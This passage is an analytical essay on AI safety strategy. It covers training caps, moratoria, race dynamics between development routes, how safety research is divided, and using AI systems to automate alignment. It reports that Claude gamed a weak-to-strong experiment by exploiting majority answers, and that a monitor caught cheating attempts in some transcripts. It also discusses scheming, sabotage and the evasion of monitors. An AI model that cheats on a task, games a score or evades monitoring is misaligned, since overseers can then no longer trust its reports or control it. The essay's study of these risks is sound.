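The arrival-rate example also assumed halving, but a cap could change the risk as well as the pace. It would shift the balance of training from imitation towards reinforcement learning, which could make language models harder to align. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. If the cap halved scaled learning's rate but raised its risk from 20 to 25 percent, the overall risk would be 28.8 percent. The extra years would then have to cut the risks of both AI routes by about 20 percent instead of 9 percent.

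On the other hand, a limit on how low perplexity can go would help keep models' reasoning in their written output, because models that predict text better need to write down fewer of their steps. It is unclear whether this benefit outweighs the harm from more reinforcement learning.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the time under a cap finding better ways to train. Larsen and his co-authors share this concern because somebody could leak or steal the unused methods, or a company could break the agreement and catch up very quickly. They would therefore like to limit research on pretraining too. They also think further training may already be able to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build still more capable systems despite the cap.

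Even so, Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal. They point out that nearly every slowdown leaves methods, chips or finished models unused, and that this makes things worse overall only if the later rush to use them does more harm than the delay did good. This is a reasonable test, but the result depends on how the cap ends, since loosening it gradually would be much safer than a sudden collapse.

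Kaplan wants companies to track three things alongside loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would suit a world with several routes better than tracking perplexity alone. A brain-like system that learned from reward might never have been trained to predict text. People are much worse at predicting the next token than language models are, so an emulation of a brilliant scientist would not come close to any perplexity limit. Developers could run the same capability tests on these systems as on language models, but only after building them, which could be too late if Byrnes is right about how suddenly brain-like AI would improve.

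### What a moratorium could do for emulation

Supporters of emulation sometimes hope that governments will halt AI once it becomes frightening, and that emulations will arrive during the halt. In the 2026 memo's model of such a halt, finishing the emulations $D$ months sooner helps most when the halt lasts on average as long as they take to build, $T$ months. The most that a head start can add to the chance of having them in time is therefore

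$$\frac{D}{eT}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. With the memo's 12-month build time and the 0.3 months that $100 million would save, the gain is at most 0.9 percentage points.

The memo takes 0.3 points as a more realistic gain, because nobody can ensure that the halt lasts the ideal length of time. It puts the chance that governments agree to a halt and emulations are useful at only 1 percent, and generously assumes that having emulations in time would then cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 points. The $100 million would therefore reduce the overall risk by about three in a million. Smaller sums do better per dollar, because $10 million saves half as much time as $100 million.

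Making the halt last longer seems more promising. If it lasts 12 months on average, it has a 37 percent chance of outlasting the 12-month build. Raising the average to 13 months adds nearly three percentage points, about three times the greatest possible gain from the $100 million, and raising it to 18 months adds about 15. Gaining a month through diplomacy might not be any cheaper than gaining one through neuroscience, but a longer halt would also benefit everyone else working on safety during it.

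A halt would also have to cover brain-like AI. If it stopped only large training runs, small groups could use the existing general AI to look for the brain's learning method. If they succeeded at a rate of 0.5 a year, they would have a 39 percent chance of finding the method within 12 months. The chance that emulations arrived before either that discovery or the collapse of the halt would then fall from 37 to 22 percent.

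### Racing to the precipice

Developers also respond to one another, and a slowdown changes what each has to do to win. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) study this in *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team $i$ has a capability $c_i$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest

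$$c_i - s_i$$

The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability $1-s_i$. The larger $\mu$ is, the more winning depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-E$ if another team wins safely. The number $E$ measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

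In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. With $n$ teams, the choice depends on what they know, and safety can never exceed 1:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses $s = \mu/(nE)$.
- If each team knows only its own capability, $c$, it chooses $s = c/(1+E(n-1))$.
- If everyone knows every capability, the leading team chooses $s = \Delta/E$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the next team.

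With an enmity of 1 and a $\mu$ of 2, these formulas give the following average risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has a smaller chance of winning and more reason to take risks. This doesn't hold when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. The winner among many teams is then likely to be very capable, so it can be careful and still win.

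More surprisingly, information can make teams in the model less careful. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by skimping on safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to skimp to stay ahead. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' all behave as though they were average. This is a problem for proposals to publish perplexity or capability scores, because companies could use the same scores to agree on a limit and to see how close the race is. However, the model does not include binding agreements, and a company is unlikely to accept a limit if it cannot check that its rivals are keeping to it.

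### When the rivals follow different routes

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume a single kind of race, so any conclusion about competing routes is an inference from their model. A language-model company can compare its benchmark scores with those of its closest rivals. It has no similar way to tell how close a brain-like AI startup is to finding the brain's learning method, and the startup may not know either. This resembles the versions of the model in which teams have less information, which are safer on average.

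But the teams in the model know how many rivals they have and how widely abilities vary. Companies on different routes may not, and they could imagine competitors that do not exist. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, when it had very few. If two teams each know only their own capability and wrongly believe there are five teams, they choose the safety levels suited to a five-team race, and the average risk rises from 33 to 73 percent. Secrecy therefore seems likely to help only if companies don't overestimate their rivals.

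Enmity could also be higher between teams on different routes. A company that makes language models might find losing to another such company disappointing but tolerable, while believing that a brain-like AI would be ruthless whoever built it. Even if that fear is reasonable, it could make the race more dangerous. With two teams that know only their own capabilities, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the average risk from 19 to 33 percent.

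Slowing only the leading route can raise the risk of disaster, most clearly in the version of the model where everyone knows who is ahead. Suppose a language-model company has a lead of 0.6 over a brain-like AI company, and enmity is 1. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent risk of disaster. If a new rule slows only language models and reduces the lead by 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, and the risk rises to 60 percent. A rule that slowed both companies equally would leave the lead unchanged. If a rule made the leader spend the lost time on safety, the delay would provide some protection, but only until the other company overtook it.

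## Dividing safety research among routes

Extra years help only if researchers spend them on the right kind of AI. Nearly all technical safety research concerns language models. Byrnes thinks this is because most researchers assume language models will grow into superintelligence. If brain-like AI arrived first, much of that research might not apply to it. But researchers who switch to brain-like AI now are probably preparing for the less likely case.

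### What one more researcher adds

Where an extra safety researcher would help most depends on how likely each route is to arrive first, how many people already work on its safety, how much progress researchers can make on it now, and how far results from one route carry over to another.

Leaving carry-over aside for a moment, let $p_i$ be the chance that route $i$ comes first, $n_i$ the number of researchers and $t_i$ their productivity. A simple measure of the total value of their work is

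$$V=\sum_i p_i\,t_i\ln n_i$$

The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so going from 50 researchers to 100 adds as much as going from 950 to 1,900. One more researcher on route $i$ adds about $p_i t_i/n_i$.

As an illustration, take 950 researchers on scaled learning and 50 on brain-like AI, with the invented arrival rates of 0.10 and 0.02 a year. If both problems are equally important and tractable, one more researcher on brain-like AI is worth

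$$\frac{0.02/50}{0.10/950}=3.8$$

times as much as one more on scaled learning. The advantage vanishes if work on brain-like AI is only 26 percent as productive, which is quite possible when nobody has a brain-like AI to experiment on.

Carry-over can also remove the advantage. If a fraction $c$ of each language-model researcher's work also helps with brain-like AI, that route already has the equivalent of $50+950c$ people. A dedicated researcher is then the better choice only if

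$$(1-c)\,\frac{0.02}{50+950c}>\frac{0.10}{950}$$

which holds when $c$ is below about 12 percent.

The actual division is much more lopsided than 950 to 50. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 people in technical AI safety and lists one, Byrnes, under brain-like AI. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* counts one to five people in that area and more than 500 who adjust the behaviour of existing models by training them on better outputs. These counts are rough. The first relies on team pages, LinkedIn and guesswork, and a commenter suggests it may be 50 to 100 percent too low.

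With 1,200 people on language models and five on brain-like AI, the formula makes an extra person on brain-like AI worth 48 times as much as an extra person on language models. That ratio is too rough to take literally, because the logarithm is least reliable for tiny groups. It makes the first researcher infinitely valuable, although somebody working alone may well achieve nothing.

A larger move gives a more sensible comparison. If 30 of 600 language-model researchers joined the five working on brain-like AI, scaled learning would lose 5 percent of its researchers and brain-like AI would have seven times as many as before. With the same arrival rates, the move is worthwhile if work on brain-like AI is at least 13 percent as productive as work on language models. A funder who hired neuroscientists instead would take almost no one away from language models.

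### Concentrating on the nearest route

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's case for working on the current kind of AI. They thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favoured "anytime" methods, which developers could quickly add to existing training, over some approaches that promise stronger guarantees but might not be ready in time. They also expected current AI methods to keep their lead, because these had most of the expertise and capital and no mature alternative was progressing as fast.

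Researchers can also find out that they are wrong by experimenting on language models. Someone who thinks a training method makes a model honest can try it now and check whether the model lies, while an error in a theory about what would make a brain-like AI honest might go unnoticed for ten years.

Work on a later route may also be easier to postpone. If scaled learning produces general AI in 2032 and brain-like AI would have come in 2045, researchers have 13 more years to work on the safety of brain-like AI, possibly with a lot of help from the earlier systems.

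Shah and colleagues focus on scaled learning and acknowledge that it may be the wrong route. If it stalls, much of their research will matter less, but so will the danger it was meant to prevent. If a different method replaces it, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate, and they will have to rethink their approach from the beginning while the new method is already advancing.

### Starting early on a route that may never arrive

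In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that researchers have to work out how to align and test the next kind of AI before it looks relevant. He expects two years at most between that point and superintelligence. Suppose 500 language-model researchers switched to working on the safety of a new method the day it first looked promising, six months before superintelligence. They would get 250 person-years of work, minus the time spent learning neuroscience. A group of 25 that started ten years earlier would do as much, and it could also do things in sequence, such as running an experiment, finding that the theory behind it was wrong, and trying another.

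Brain-like AI is also less speculative than most hypothetical machines because people can study brains now, so preparing for it is a better hedge than preparing for a wholly unknown design. If Byrnes is wrong about the speed of takeoff, researchers will have more time to switch and the case for starting early is weaker. Even then, a few dozen people seems a more reasonable number than one to five for a route with perhaps a one-in-six chance of arriving first.

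### What carries over

Work on keeping a model's reasoning readable transfers least to other routes, because it depends on the system doing much of its thinking in written words, which neither a brain-like AI nor an emulation would have to do.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, is harder to classify. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that learns which patterns of internal activity go with a behavior such as lying. They can also steer a model by adding such a pattern to its activity while it runs. Arb Research describes a small group of researchers who expect neither method to transfer if later AI runs on something different, such as neuromorphic hardware.

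That seems too pessimistic about brain-like AI on ordinary chips, since its operators could record its activity just as easily. They could use the same technique, but would have to train new probes because the earlier findings would not carry over. They would also have to keep retraining the probes as the system learned, since one trained in January might be misleading by June. An emulation could be easier in one respect, because a willing person could supply training examples by lying on request.

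Safety results do not always carry over even from one language model to another. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model with a much weaker one as its teacher, which stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

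Those scores were for chat tasks on small open models. Anthropic also tried the two best methods on other tasks. The best scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. On Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's own full-sized models, the best method produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea there and thinks the failure may reflect the limits of an early trial. Still, if a method can fail to carry over from one language model to another, nobody should assume it will work on a machine that learns differently.

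Tests of capability should carry over fairly well from one route to another. A test of whether an AI can break into a computer network does not depend on how the AI was built, though testers would have to repeat it on an AI that kept learning. Tests of alignment are more specific because they look for faults that language models are known to have, such as flattery. A brain-like AI that never learned from human approval might have quite different faults.

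Researchers in the theory of agents, often called agent foundations, try to define goals and agency mathematically so that their results would apply to any machine, whichever route produced it. They have no system to test, so it is hard to tell whether they are making progress. The field has also shrunk. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists MIRI's team of ten as having closed in 2024, which leaves about eight people in the agent foundations category.

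Computer security research applies well across routes because each one ends in a program running on a computer. Shah and colleagues propose treating an AI as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. The same precautions would make sense for an emulation. But they protect only the projects that adopt them. If Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of groups could train a brain-like AI, most might not take these precautions.

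Institutions carry over from one route to another if they do not depend on one way of building AI. An agency with skilled testers and the power to inspect laboratories would be useful on any route, but a limit on training computation might not be.

This probably puts carry-over to brain-like AI above 12 percent, which in the simple model would remove the case for a dedicated researcher. But the model treats all safety work as interchangeable. Researchers would not learn from better security or better inspectors how to write a reward function that makes a brain-like AI care about people. If that is what safety still lacks, a few people working on it directly could still be very valuable.

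### Letting early AI systems do the work

Researchers could perhaps concentrate on language models and then have those models do the safety work for whatever comes next. Shah and colleagues use the term bootstrapping for this approach, in which AI systems that people have already aligned help design and align their successors, and do it better than people could. A participant in the discussion of *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that such systems could vastly exceed all existing alignment work within a year, even if they were no cleverer than people, provided they were perfectly aligned, cheap and a hundred times as fast.

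There is now some evidence that part of this works. Later in 2026, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to fix ten faults in language models, including deception and flattery. Claude's methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the fault, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six experienced safety researchers averaged 20 percent. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, so the comparison overstates Claude's advantage.

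In a second test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus that Anthropic released.

This succeeded on a full-sized model where the earlier experiment had failed, perhaps because Claude could try its ideas on the model it was meant to fix. Nobody could do that for brain-like AI until somebody had built it. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning, the kind of training most likely to undo them.

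### Whether people could trust the results

Bootstrapping needs a trustworthy first system. Monitoring and restricted access can prevent an untrustworthy AI from doing severe damage, but Shah and colleagues point out that these measures cannot make it work as well as it can. Sabotage is also hard to spot in research that nobody has done before.

Claude's conduct in the experiments was good but not perfect. In the first, Claude, working as a researcher, noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. In the second, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 percent. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because the model still tends to mention its cheating in its reasoning. There will be less reason for that optimism if later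 models write down less of their reasoning.

Even an AI with no hidden aims could give people false confidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research contains many tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding whether the result of an honesty test on a small model applies to a larger one. An AI that learns from human approval will make fewer of the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss.

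Another problem with combining many results is that they may share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next AI is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of its own. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it is scheming, and that each study would miss a schemer half the time and never raise a false alarm. If the ten studies are independent and none finds scheming, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,000. If they all depend on the same assumption, so that they succeed or fail together, it falls only to 1 in 9. Copies of one model share nearly all their assumptions, many more than human researchers do.

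Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, neither of them ready. Developers could train AI researchers on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill transfers, or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones. Anthropic's experiment was partly an attempt at the first. In its technical write-up, Anthropic suggests that a general way for weak models to supervise strong ones would let AI researchers take on problems without a clear score.

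A change of route would make the plan even harder to carry out. In the version Bowkis and colleagues examine, each AI helps check the next, and the hope is that the two are never far apart in ability. A language model checking a slightly better one could rely on much of what people had learned about the previous model. If the next system were brain-like, most of that evidence would be about a different kind of machine, and on Byrnes's account the jump in ability might also be enormous.

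### Whether safety research would keep up

Bootstrapping also fails if AI speeds up capability research much more than safety research. Suppose that, at the pace of human researchers, the next route is eight years away and making it safe would take six. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, the route arrives in two years and the safety work is done in 18 months, six months early. If capability research is still four times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, the safety work takes three years and finishes a year after the route arrives.

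Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research about equally in the near future, because both involve writing code, running experiments and preparing data, but they find the longer term hard to predict. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect safety research to lag, because a developer can usually measure whether a model has become more capable but cannot safely deploy a powerful AI just to see whether it misbehaves. Anthropic's results fit both views so far. Claude did very well on safety problems where results could be scored, and Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing good tests of them. According to METR, capabilities are already improving faster.

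More human researchers would help, but the number of people in technical safety has been growing by about 21 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in a little over three and a half years. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thinks the number working on capabilities is growing by 30 to 40 percent a year.

The gap could be especially wide for brain-like AI. An automated researcher looking for the cortex's learning rule could run each candidate and score it by how well it learned. One looking for the origin of human compassion would have no such score, and many of its experiments would be slowed by the need for living animals. Giving both the same language model would probably speed up the search for the learning rule first, and that search is the more dangerous one.

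Byrnes thinks help from brain-like AI would come too late. He expects that a system good enough to contribute to alignment research could invent superintelligence far more easily than it could make it safe. In the 2026 experiments, Claude proposed, tested and revised its own methods, which is some evidence against his expectation that language models will remain ordinary research tools. The experiments do not show that Claude could do the conceptual work he has in mind.

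Companies could give safety research a head start. If a new model appeared every four months and safety researchers could use each one during the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying, they would have the best model to themselves about 12 percent of the time. A longer wait would increase this small advantage.

Researchers could also start with tasks that help safety more than capabilities and whose results people can check. One such task is tracing neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, the areas Byrnes most wants to understand. An AI could do most of the tracing, and experts could check a random sample against the original images, so researchers could use the resulting map without having to trust the AI's judgement about alignment.
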